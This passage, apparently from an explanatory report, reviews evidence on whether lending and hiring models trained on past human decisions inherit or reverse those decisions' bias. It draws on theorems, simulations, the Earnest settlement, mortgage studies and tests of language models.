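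The same reasoning applies to managers who favor a group. If a manager holds the group's applicants to a lower standard, more of the weaker ones get in, and a model trained on the performance of those who got in will give everyone in the group lower scores.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

To test whether the theorem's pattern appears in realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. In policing, the biased decision is to search someone, so officers who are biased against African Americans search them on weaker suspicion. A smaller share of those searches then turns up contraband, and a model trained on the results should rate African Americans as less risky.

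The researchers kept only the stops in which police had searched someone, so they knew whether each person was carrying contraband. They treated age, sex, build, time and place as recorded information, and the officer's stated reason for the stop as known to the officer but not to the engineer. They used half of the data to estimate each person's risk from all of this information. In the other half, they treated people whose estimated risk was below a cutoff as if they had never been searched. They controlled how biased the simulated officers were by setting different cutoffs for white and African American people. Half of the people always remained searched, and the share of searches that fell on African Americans ranged from 80 to 95 percent.

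They then trained a model on each version of the data and counted how many African Americans it placed in the riskier half. As the officers became more biased, this number fell if the model predicted contraband among people who were searched. It rose if the model predicted the search itself, or if it predicted contraband for everyone and treated people who weren't searched as carrying none.

The simulation shows that the pattern holds in a finite, messy dataset with an ordinary statistical model. It is weaker evidence about real policing, because the researchers chose the form of the added bias to match their theory. They also did not measure whether the real officers' unrecorded impressions were any good, and the reversal depends on that.

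*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a firm's profits under the first two models in the table above. It finds that the firm earns more with the clone when prejudice in the original decisions exceeds a certain level. This is plausible, because the more selective the manager was with a group, the more the reversing model overrates the rest of that group.

### What a model of a judge removes

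Many organizations have records of their decisions but not of the outcomes. They can still hope for greater consistency, and there is old evidence that consistency helps. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who judged from personality-test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, and found that the formulas were on average more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a similar result for a university committee that selected graduate students.

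A formula fitted to a person's judgments can outperform that person because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or has just seen a striking case may judge the same profile differently than on another day. These variations are unrelated to the profile, so they average out when someone fits a formula to hundreds of judgments. The resulting formula applies the clinician's usual policy every time.

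A consistent bias is part of that usual policy. Suppose an assessor scores applicants on merit, subtracts five points from everyone in group B, and also makes random errors of up to ten points in either direction. A formula fitted to enough of these scores will average out the random errors but keep the five-point penalty. It will be more accurate than the assessor and just as biased. The penalties in the St George's program were consistent in the same way. Removing the random errors can even leave the disfavored group worse off, because an error in an applicant's favor sometimes lifted one of its members above the cutoff.

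### Inconsistent decisions as accidental experiments

Noise can also help if the records contain outcomes. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of little-known colleges may interview one when in a good mood, and the company then finds out how that person does. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that a model can learn from such lapses because they work like small, unplanned experiments.

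In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for an interview. The better type passes with probability $p_1$ and the other with a lower probability, $p_0$. The recruiter has a taste for the worse type, but random moods sometimes outweigh it, so the better type gets the interview with probability $q$, which is at most one half. The engineer sees only each candidate's type and whether the candidate was interviewed and passed. Everyone else counts as a failure. The average label is therefore $q\,p_1$ for the better type and $(1-q)\,p_0$ for the worse, and the algorithm always picks the type with the higher average. It picks the better type if

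$$q\ >\ \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

If the better type passes 60 percent of the time and the worse type 40 percent, the recruiter must have chosen the better type more than 40 percent of the time.

| Recruiter picks the better type | Average label, better type | Average label, worse type | Algorithm picks | Pass rate, recruiter's choices | Pass rate, algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 0% | 40% | Worse type | 40% | 40% |
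| 30% | 18% | 28% | Worse type | 46% | 40% |
| 45% | 27% | 22% | Better type | 49% | 60% |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the algorithm copies their choices exactly. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the algorithm does worse than the recruiter, because the better candidates no longer get the occasional interview by luck. When the inconsistency is above the threshold, the algorithm corrects the recruiter's choice every time, but it still understates the better type's advantage. In the last row, the better type is about 1.2 times as good according to the average labels, when the true ratio is 1.5.

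Cowgill uses the same label as the third model in the hiring example, which Rambachan and Roth prove inherits bias. The two results are compatible. In Cowgill's model too, a stronger preference for the worse type lowers the better type's average label. But he compares the algorithm's choices with the recruiter's, and an algorithm that always picks the type with the higher average can choose very differently from the recruiter once the ranking of the two averages changes.

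Cowgill reads the model optimistically because psychologists find a great deal of noise in human judgment. But the condition is demanding. If the two groups are equally good, the threshold is 50 percent, and a recruiter with any bias stays below it. Noise can therefore lead the algorithm to pick the disfavored group only if its members are better than the favored group's, by a margin that grows with the bias. When the groups have equal ability, the usual case in arguments about discrimination, the algorithm in this model always picks the favored group.

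A company could not tell from ordinary testing which side of the threshold it is on. An algorithm that copies a consistent recruiter predicts held-out records very well, while one that corrects an inconsistent recruiter disagrees with many of the recorded decisions. Cowgill points out that engineers who look for a model that fits the data well tend to avoid the cases where an algorithm could do the most to reduce bias.

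### The field experiment

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The inputs came from résumé text, such as colleges, employers, skills and word stems, and generally left out names and demographic data.

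The algorithm was trained to predict whether the company had made an applicant an offer. The introduction describes it as predicting who would pass the company's interviews, which sounds like an outcome. But the designers ignored the distinction between the two stages of screening, so an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after a glance at the résumé counted as a failure, just like one who did badly in the interviews. The label therefore combined recruiters' and interviewers' decisions and did not measure job performance.

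During the experiment, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of this group, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview. The other half and everyone below the threshold went through the usual screening by people. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Human screeners also chose about half of the algorithm's picks, and about a fifth of the picks withdrew. The comparison therefore depends on the remaining 30 percent, whom the algorithm approved but people would have rejected. Roughly 120 of them were in the half with guaranteed interviews. They were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined also added and deleted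 more lines of code, a rough measure of productivity.

Cowgill reports that the gains came from untraditional candidates, including graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience, and the introduction also lists women and racial minorities. The theory predicts gains from such candidates, whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently. However, the 2020 draft gives no figures for these groups, and its sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise have headings but no text. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the algorithm found good candidates whom people missed than that it did so because of noise in the records.

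The design also limits what the experiment can show about fairness. The random draw could only add interviews, so the experiment didn't test what would have happened to the other 39,000 applicants if the algorithm had replaced the screeners. A recruiter might have interviewed some of them despite having doubts.

The benefit may not last if recruiters defer to the algorithm, because they would stop making the inconsistent choices that its successor would need to learn from. Among candidates who hadn't withdrawn, screeners agreed with the algorithm's choice 60 percent of the time when they didn't know it and 85 percent of the time when they had been told.

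### Outcomes that are wrong or missing

Both theories depend on how well the organization measures success. Rambachan and Roth assume that this measurement is unbiased. In the example with the three labels, suppose supervisors fail to credit one success in four among recruits from group B. The recorded success rate for B falls from 80 to 60 percent, the same as A's, and the reversal disappears. If supervisors fail to credit more than one in four, the outcome model favors A, as the clone does.

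Cowgill works out a similar limit. If evaluators discount the better type's successes by a share $\delta$, its average label falls to $q\,p_1(1-\delta)$. With pass rates of 60 and 40 percent, a discount of one third makes the two types look equally good even in perfectly balanced data. With a larger discount, no amount of noise in the selection helps correct the bias. This limit matters for the field experiment because the interviewers didn't know who had chosen a candidate but could see the candidate's sex and race. If they were biased, their bias affected both the data the algorithm learned from and the verdicts used to measure its success.

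If the manager never hires anyone from a group, the records contain no outcomes for that group. The theorem on bias reversal excludes this case because it requires every kind of person to have some chance of selection. A real model will still score people from the missing group, but it has to extrapolate from other people, and the records can't show whether those scores are right.

Partial gaps cause a milder form of the same problem. The employer in the example knows that 80 percent of the people it hired from B succeeded, but it doesn't know how the half it turned away would have done. B's true success rate could be anywhere from 40 percent, if all of them would have failed, to 90 percent, if all would have succeeded. Group A's rate of 60 percent lies inside that range, so the employer can't tell from the records which group has the higher success rate. Counting the rejected applicants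 as failures puts B at the bottom of its range.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the problem more generally. When decision-makers see things that are missing from the data, the researchers can narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single figure, they must assume that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same records, and that everyone had a real chance of being selected and of being turned down. The first assumption fails whenever a manager's private impressions help predict the outcome, and those same impressions produce bias reversal.

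An organization can also collect the missing outcomes. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screener that gives some weight to trying candidates from underrepresented groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the missing outcomes and updates its estimates as it accepts more people. In three partly simulated settings, it became nearly as fair as an agent that could see everyone's outcome. But it learned by making new decisions, and the researchers leave learning from historical records alone to future work.

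## What does the evidence from credit show?

In lending, the closest documented case of a model copying staff decisions involves Earnest, the student-loan company mentioned earlier. The Massachusetts attorney general settled with the company in July 2025. No court tested the allegations, and Earnest denies them.

### The Earnest settlement

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes models that scored each applicant and recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters (the staff who assess applications) could override both recommendations. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list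 of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount even if the score called for a higher rate. Internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

Earnest started refinancing student loans in 2015 and making new ones in 2019. The office alleges in paragraph 58(c) that Earnest designed its model for new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its refinancing decisions, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair. If so, the model was meant to reproduce past decisions, like Franglen's program at St George's. It's unclear from the document whether Earnest's engineers trained the model on those decisions or wrote rules to match them. If they trained it, the missing records of exceptions would have made it hard to separate the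 underwriters' overrides from the old model's recommendations.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), refers more loosely to models trained on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". In the settlement document, the discretion behind the refinancing model was in choosing which variables to include. Only paragraph 58(c) is about copying decisions on applicants.

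A separate allegation concerns one of those variables, the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. The refinancing model used it until September 2017, and the office alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Such a variable can produce a disparity even if every underwriter has always been fair, so the allegation isn't evidence that the model copied unfair decisions. But if the later model learned from refinancing decisions made before September 2017, it could have reproduced some of the variable's effect after Earnest stopped using it.

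The settlement also gives an example of recorded reasons that were not the true ones. Employees who refused an application had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the true reason wasn't listed, they picked another.

In the settlement, Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a school-rank variable, and to drop a rule that automatically refused non-citizens without a green card. It must also test its models for unfair lending every year, list the data used to train each one, document every decision in which an underwriter exercises judgment, and report to the attorney general. The attorney general's office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement contains no estimate of how much unequal treatment any model inherited.

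### Records of decisions and records of repayment

Copying a lender's decisions requires records of its approvals and refusals, which most mortgage lenders in the United States must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), each entry gives the lender's decision, the property's location, and the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income. Since 2018, larger lenders have also had to report credit scores, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the property's value, and any recommendation from automated underwriting software.

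These data don't show whether borrowers repaid, so Bhutta and colleagues used separate records from Ginnie Mae, a government agency that guarantees securities backed by mortgages. Repayment records are selective labels, meaning they cover only people who got a loan, so a model trained on them can estimate risk but can't learn whom the lender refused. The records may also include the interest rate, which is another of the lender's decisions, so an engineer could use them to copy a lender's prices.

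Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, used the mortgage disclosure data for the most direct test of cloning in credit. He took about two million applications from 2018 and changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials until the group's denial rate doubled. He then trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning model, to predict the altered decisions from the applicant's finances, the type of property, and the state and county, but not ethnicity. He set the model's cutoff so that it denied about as many people overall as the altered records did.

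| Decisions | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 6.2% | 3.3 points |
| With added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | 13.1 points |
| Model trained on the biased decisions | 17.3% | 6.4% | 10.9 points |

The model reproduced most of the added gap without data on anyone's ethnicity, but it could not identify the Hispanic applicants Tenev had picked at random. Among Hispanic applicants, its scores matched the original denials much better than the altered ones. So the model shifted the extra denials from the applicants Tenev had picked to people whose finances looked weak, or whose county and other details resembled those of Hispanic applicants in general.

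In a second version, Tenev denied applicants in the neighborhoods with the highest shares of Hispanic residents, whatever the applicants' own ethnicity. The model's only information about location was the county, a much larger area, but it still denied many of these applicants. Both experiments show that ordinary mortgage data contain proxies strong enough for a model to learn a bias from them. They don't show how biased real mortgage decisions are, because Tenev chose the amount of bias himself.

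### How much unequal treatment is there to copy?

Bhutta and colleagues tried to measure how much racial bias affects mortgage lending, using nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White ones. The researchers compared these decisions with the recommendations of government-backed underwriting software, which predicts default and can't use race or neighborhood. If lenders had followed the software, the gap in denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points. On average, Black applicants had credit scores more than 40 points lower and borrowed more relative to their income and the property's value.

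But lenders often overrode the software. They were more likely to deny a minority applicant it had recommended, and to approve a White applicant it had not. The researchers therefore compared applicants with the same recommendation, then controlled for credit score, debts, income, loan size, county, lender and several other factors.

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in denials | Hispanic–White gap in denials |
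|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Same recommendation and similar on the other factors | 2 points | 1 point |

Even the last row may overstate discrimination. The software isn't given applicants' race, yet it was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White ones with the same recorded finances. The two groups must have differed on something that was available to the software but not to the researchers, such as cash reserves. Lenders that were strict with comparable White applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants, while the most lenient lenders had almost none. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders applied tough standards to everyone on factors missing from the data.

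That would reflect well on the lenders, but not necessarily on an agent trained on the same data. If cash reserves explain the 2 points and the log doesn't record reserves, the agent may give even Black applicants with ample savings a slightly lower chance of approval, as the refund agent did with group B customers who had receipts.

The age of the log matters too. Alicia Munnell and colleagues studied lending in the early 1990s and found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the gap's decline since then to better compliance with fair lending law. An agent trained on the older decisions would have had much more unequal treatment to learn.

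Other research found more discrimination by human lenders. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes a study by Robert Bartlett and colleagues. They found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. They estimated that from 2009 to 2015, loan officers rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants because of discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues object that the later published version of this study didn't control for credit scores and other key factors. In their own data, the unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at online lenders that automate more of the process. With the better controls, there is little sign that human judgment in approval decisions is now a large source of unequal treatment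 in US mortgages.

Mortgage applicants can also drop out before or after the lender's decision. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) examined 37 million applications, and counted those never completed, those withdrawn, and approved loans that applicants turned down. A log of approvals and denials omits all three. This could hide unequal treatment, because Bhutta and colleagues found evidence that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service. Lenders also often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. If staff had helped some applicants less with their paperwork, an agent trained on the final decisions would learn from weaker applications and seemingly reasonable denials, with no record of the unequal help.

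### Repayment models and reject inference

A lender can train a model to predict repayment instead of copying its staff's decisions, but the model can still treat groups differently. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform that made every decision automatically. They compared the lender's annual return on loans to different groups, since a lower return suggests that a group got better terms than its risk justified. The return was 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3 percent on loans to men and 9.1 percent on loans to women.

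The researchers traced the differences to errors in predicting risk. They didn't have the platform's risk scores, so they trained a model on the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The error in favor of Black borrowers resembles bias reversal, but that theory requires earlier lenders to have held them to a higher standard, which the audit doesn't show. A simpler explanation is that the same financial details predict repayment differently in different groups. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but lenders can't legally use either. The returns also come only from people who got loans, so they don't show whether the platform refused the right people.

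Lenders have long worried about this missing group. To add refused applicants to the training data, they can guess how those applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) defines this practice, called reject inference, as a set of techniques that assign labels to rejected cases.

Guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid can bring old refusals back into a model meant to learn from repayment. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 800 have sound finances and a 90 percent chance of repaying, and 200 have weak finances and a 60 percent chance. Staff refuse everyone with weak finances, as well as 300 people from group B with sound finances. An analyst then assumes that everyone the staff refused had a 60 percent chance of repaying.

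| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment rate after adding guesses for those refused | 84% | 75% |
| True repayment rate if everyone had got a loan | 84% | 84% |

A model trained on the approved borrowers would learn no difference between the groups. After reject inference, it learns a gap of 9 points, which comes entirely from the 300 unfair refusals. This is a milder form of the mistake the employer made in the earlier example by counting everyone not hired as a failure.

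The analyst could avoid this problem by guessing from each person's finances alone. The 300 people would then look like the approved applicants, and both groups would come out at 84 percent. The problem arises when the analyst treats the refusal itself as evidence of risk. Real methods often do this to some extent, because a competent lender's refusals are informative. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a simple model scores the refused applicants, and the researchers keep the labels it is most confident about but deliberately add more "bad" labels than "good" ones. If staff refused too many people from one group, this could add too many bad labels for that group.

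*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes alternatives. One is to model approval and default together, using a statistical method developed by the economist James Heckman. Another is to buy more information about refused applicants from a credit bureau. This replaces some of the guesswork with evidence, but it isn't realistic for every lender.

Some people who work on access to credit see reject inference as a remedy. Women's World Banking, a nonprofit that promotes women's access to finance, argues in *Beyond Biases* that it can weaken the feedback loop in which mistaken refusals shape later models. The nonprofit's full report (2024) presents reject inference as a way to find creditworthy people whom lenders refused by mistake. In the example, the technique does this if the analyst uses only the applicants' finances. Researchers disagree about whether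 it improves predictions. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains.

### What a language model brings to a loan application

The models discussed so far in this section all learned from lending data. A language model can also judge a loan application without having seen any lender's records. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2024, revised 2025), Cook and Kazinnik measured the racial bias of five open models used this way.

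The researchers simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose ages, incomes, debts and credit scores resembled those of real borrowers. Each model recommended an interest rate for every applicant twice, once with the applicant described as Black and once as white, with everything else the same. The researchers then repeated the test, replacing race with the applicant's university, which was either Howard, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black. The table shows how much higher the recommended rates were for Black applicants on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

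| Model | Race stated | University as the only clue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

The gaps depended heavily on what other information the prompts included. When a prompt gave only race and a credit score, Command R recommended interest rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants than for white ones. Adding financial details reversed this bias. In another test that gave only race and credit score, Mistral recommended higher rates for Black applicants with low credit scores but was also more confident about approving them.

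Cook and Kazinnik compared the models with human lenders using a 2022 study by Stephen Popick, which found a racial gap of 13.1 basis points in historical mortgage lending, or 6.5 after controlling for similar financial details. Four of the five models had a gap above 6.5 basis points when the prompt stated the applicant's race, and three did when it gave only the university. A different study, with more controls and a broader set of loans, found a gap of only about 0.5 basis points in human lending. So the models look either somewhat or much more biased than human lenders, depending on which estimate is right.

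Cook and Kazinnik also tried to reduce the bias inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", and extracted a pattern representing the difference. They then added or subtracted some of this pattern while the model processed an application. This reduced the average size of the gaps by about a third across the tests, and by about 70 percent in the best cases. With race stated, Mistral's gap fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points, but the smaller Llama model's gap barely moved, from 6.5 to 6.1. The researchers chose the adjustment strength that worked best on the simulated applicants, so it may work less well on new ones. Closing the gap also doesn't always make loans cheaper. In one demonstration, they closed it by raising white applicants' rates to match the higher rates for Black applicants.

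This experiment tests a model's existing bias, not its imitation of a lender. So does *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), which gave eight commercial models real mortgage applications with the race and credit score varied. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, to "use no bias" eliminated its approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such instructions only mask a bias, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found nearly equal mortgage approval rates in a model that was still racially biased internally.

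Bowen and colleagues also compared the interest rates GPT-4 Turbo recommended with those real lenders charged on a separate set of approved loans. Once they controlled for credit risk, the lenders' rates showed no racial gap, and neither did the model's if the prompt left out race. When they added the borrower's actual race to the prompt, the model recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, although Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. A lender that used this model could have introduced a bias that its past rates didn't contain.

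These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones still react to names. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models on the paperwork that precedes a mortgage decision, including finding transfers from abroad in an applicant's bank statements. It inserted transfers that differed only in the sender's name. The models classified 15.7 percent of transfers from senders with English names as foreign, and a far higher share of those from senders with names from other languages. Writing Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the bias only to about the level for Spanish and French names. An agent that makes this mistake could weaken an application before anyone decides on it.

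In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to eight real loan records from Ghana, Germany or the United States as examples in the prompt. The examples improved the models' predictions, but their effect on the gap between men and women varied with the country and data format. Without examples, one model tuned for financial tasks had a 16-point gap between creditworthy men and women in the German data, while a closely related model had a 7-point gap. Azime and colleagues warn that financial tuning could amplify historical bias, but their results can't establish this because they didn't compare the models' gaps with any gap in the decisions the models had learned from. They also describe some of the labels as repayment, although they call the task loan approval.

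No published study appears to have trained a language model on a real lender's decisions and measured how much of the staff's unequal treatment it inherited. Tenev's study comes closest, but he simulated the bias and didn't use a language model. A direct test would have to compare the model's decisions on the same applications before and after that training. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a bias the model already had for one it learned from the lender.

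## What does the evidence from hiring show?

Lenders eventually find out who repays, but employers get performance data only on the few applicants they hire. Their models therefore often predict an earlier result, such as whether an applicant passed the interviews. The employer's staff decide that result too, so a model that avoids copying the recruiters' decisions can still copy the interviewers'.

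### One company's recruiting records

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters saw only the online applications and rejected 95 percent of them. About one in ten of the people they sent on to interviews joined the company. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires. These totals alone don't show how much of the disparity came from unequal treatment.

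Li and colleagues trained models to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer from the company. They used only applicants who had been interviewed. They rejected two other common labels, the recruiter's decision about whom to interview and a label that counts everyone without an interview as a failure, because both confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. Their own label still depends on the interviewers, who graded candidates on criteria that included cultural fit and then voted. They accept that these votes may be biased and treat the results as a test of how well a model meets the company's own standards.

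One model used ordinary supervised learning. It learned from interviews from 2016 and 2017, then picked the later applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its data, so that it could learn about them. Both picked as many people as the recruiters had and updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share the company hires |
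|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The supervised model cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while the share who were women rose. When the researchers trained the model to predict offers instead of hires, the Black and Hispanic share fell below 2 percent. So the low share isn't mainly due to Black and Hispanic candidates turning down offers.

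Training a model on the results of selected people can reverse a bias, as in Rambachan and Roth's theorem, but only if recruiters know something useful that isn't in the records. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those picked by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those picked by lenient ones, so these recruiters apparently had no such knowledge. Holding one group to a higher bar would therefore not have made its interviewees look stronger. The data can't show whether the supervised model gave Black and Hispanic applicants low scores because of biased interviewers, real differences in qualifications, or too few examples to learn from.

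Li and colleagues also cloned the recruiters with a model that predicted whom they would interview. It ranked an applicant who got an interview above one who didn't 77 percent of the time, but it was poor at finding people the company wanted. The researchers had the clone and the supervised model each pick half of the people who had been interviewed. The company had hired about 7 percent of the candidates whom only the clone picked, compared with 17 percent of those whom only the supervised model picked. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they imitated because the clinicians' usual policy was sound. The recruiters' usual policy had little to do with who succeeded, so applying it more consistently would not have helped.

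The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. The researchers used the outcomes of interviewed applicants with similar records to infer those people's chances of being hired. This is more defensible here than in most settings, since recruiters had little information that the data lacked. A separate check used applicants who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3 percent of those with low scores, and the high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. But neither model was used to make actual interview decisions, and each could learn only from the applicants it picked whom recruiters had also interviewed.

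### How the exploration bonus works

The exploring model gives an applicant with recorded traits $x$ the score

$$\hat{p}(x) + 1.96\,B(x), \qquad B(x)=\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}$$

$\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted chance of being hired, $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant, and $V$ measures how much each trait varies among the people whose results are in the model's data. The bonus $B$ is large for someone who differs from the average in ways that are rare in that data. Multiplying $B$ by 1.96 puts the score near the top of the range of plausible values, so the model ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

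With a single yes-or-no trait, the bonus for a person who has it is $\sqrt{(1-p)/k}$, where $k$ is the number of people in the training data with the trait and $p$ is their share of the total. Suppose the model has results for 1,000 people, of whom 50 changed careers. A career changer with a predicted chance of 10 percent gets a bonus of 27 points, for a score of 37. A conventional candidate with a predicted chance of 25 percent gets a bonus of about 1 point, for a score of 26, so the career changer gets the interview.

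Now suppose the company interviews 150 more career changers and they do no better than predicted. Their bonus falls to 13 points and their score to 23, while the conventional candidate's score is 28, so the model no longer ranks career changers higher. If they had done well, the model's prediction for them would have risen and they would have kept getting interviews. At the Fortune 500 company, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's picks did not clearly decline over the 16 months of the test. This suggests that the results did not lower the model's estimates, though the period was short.

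The bonus covers every recorded trait, including race. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so the model had treated being Asian as a common trait. Without that information, it classed more of the same people as unusual because of their less common degrees and jobs.

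The researchers also tried a quota that made the supervised model's picks match the makeup of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to having to meet the quota in every batch of 100 applicants, even when a later batch might have stronger candidates.

### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon's experimental résumé screener, the best-known hiring model accused of learning bias, is poorly documented. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool disadvantaged women and that Amazon had scrapped it. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* dates its development to 2014. The law firm Winston Cooks, in its *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against a different company, writes that Amazon gave the tool up in 2017. According to the complaint, the tool had no field for gender, but it marked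 down graduates of women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", and it favored wording more common among men.

Descriptions of the data used to train Amazon's hiring tool differ. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* describes a decade of Amazon's hiring data, which showed a tendency to hire men. Winston Cooks describes résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. These two kinds of data would affect a model differently. Suppose 80 percent of applicants were men, but Amazon had hired 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women. The word "women's" would then not predict an applicant's chances, and nothing in the hiring decisions would lead a model trained on them to penalize it. A mostly male pool could still cause the penalty if the tool looked for résumés that resembled those in its training data.

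Neither account specifies what the tool was trained to predict, so it's unclear whether it copied unequal treatment by Amazon's recruiters. The episode is better evidence that a model can infer gender from a résumé that has no gender field.

### Training on deliberately biased scores

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) removes this kind of doubt by using labels with a known bias. Its dataset contains 24,000 invented applicants, each with a short biography and seven ratings, including education, experience and languages. The labels are two sets of scores. One combines the ratings using weights chosen by human resources experts and ignores gender. The other gives women lower scores, as a prejudiced assessor might.

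The researchers used two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, without changing them. For each, they trained a small network to predict an applicant's score from the ratings and the language model's output for the biography. The ratings didn't include gender, so the network could pick it up only from the biography. The network then ranked applicants it had not trained on, and the researchers counted the women among the top 500. They also counted how many of the 500 applicants with the highest fair scores were in that group.

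| Scores used in training | Treatment of gender clues | Women in top 500, BERT | Women in top 500, RoBERTa | Best applicants found, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Left in | 51.4% | 52.2% | 78.2% |
| Biased | Left in | 30.6% | 33.0% | 71.2% |
| Biased | Words masked | 49.2% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| Biased | Internal signal reduced | 45.8% | 45.4% | 83.0% |

When the screener trained on biased scores, women's share of the shortlist fell from about half to less than a third. It missed 45 percent of the women who belonged in the top 500, compared with 20 percent when it trained on fair scores. Internally, the network grouped applicants by profession after training on fair scores but mostly by gender after training on biased ones, though nobody had trained it to recognize gender. The paper doesn't give the size of the penalty in the biased scores, so we can't calculate what fraction of it the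 network learned.

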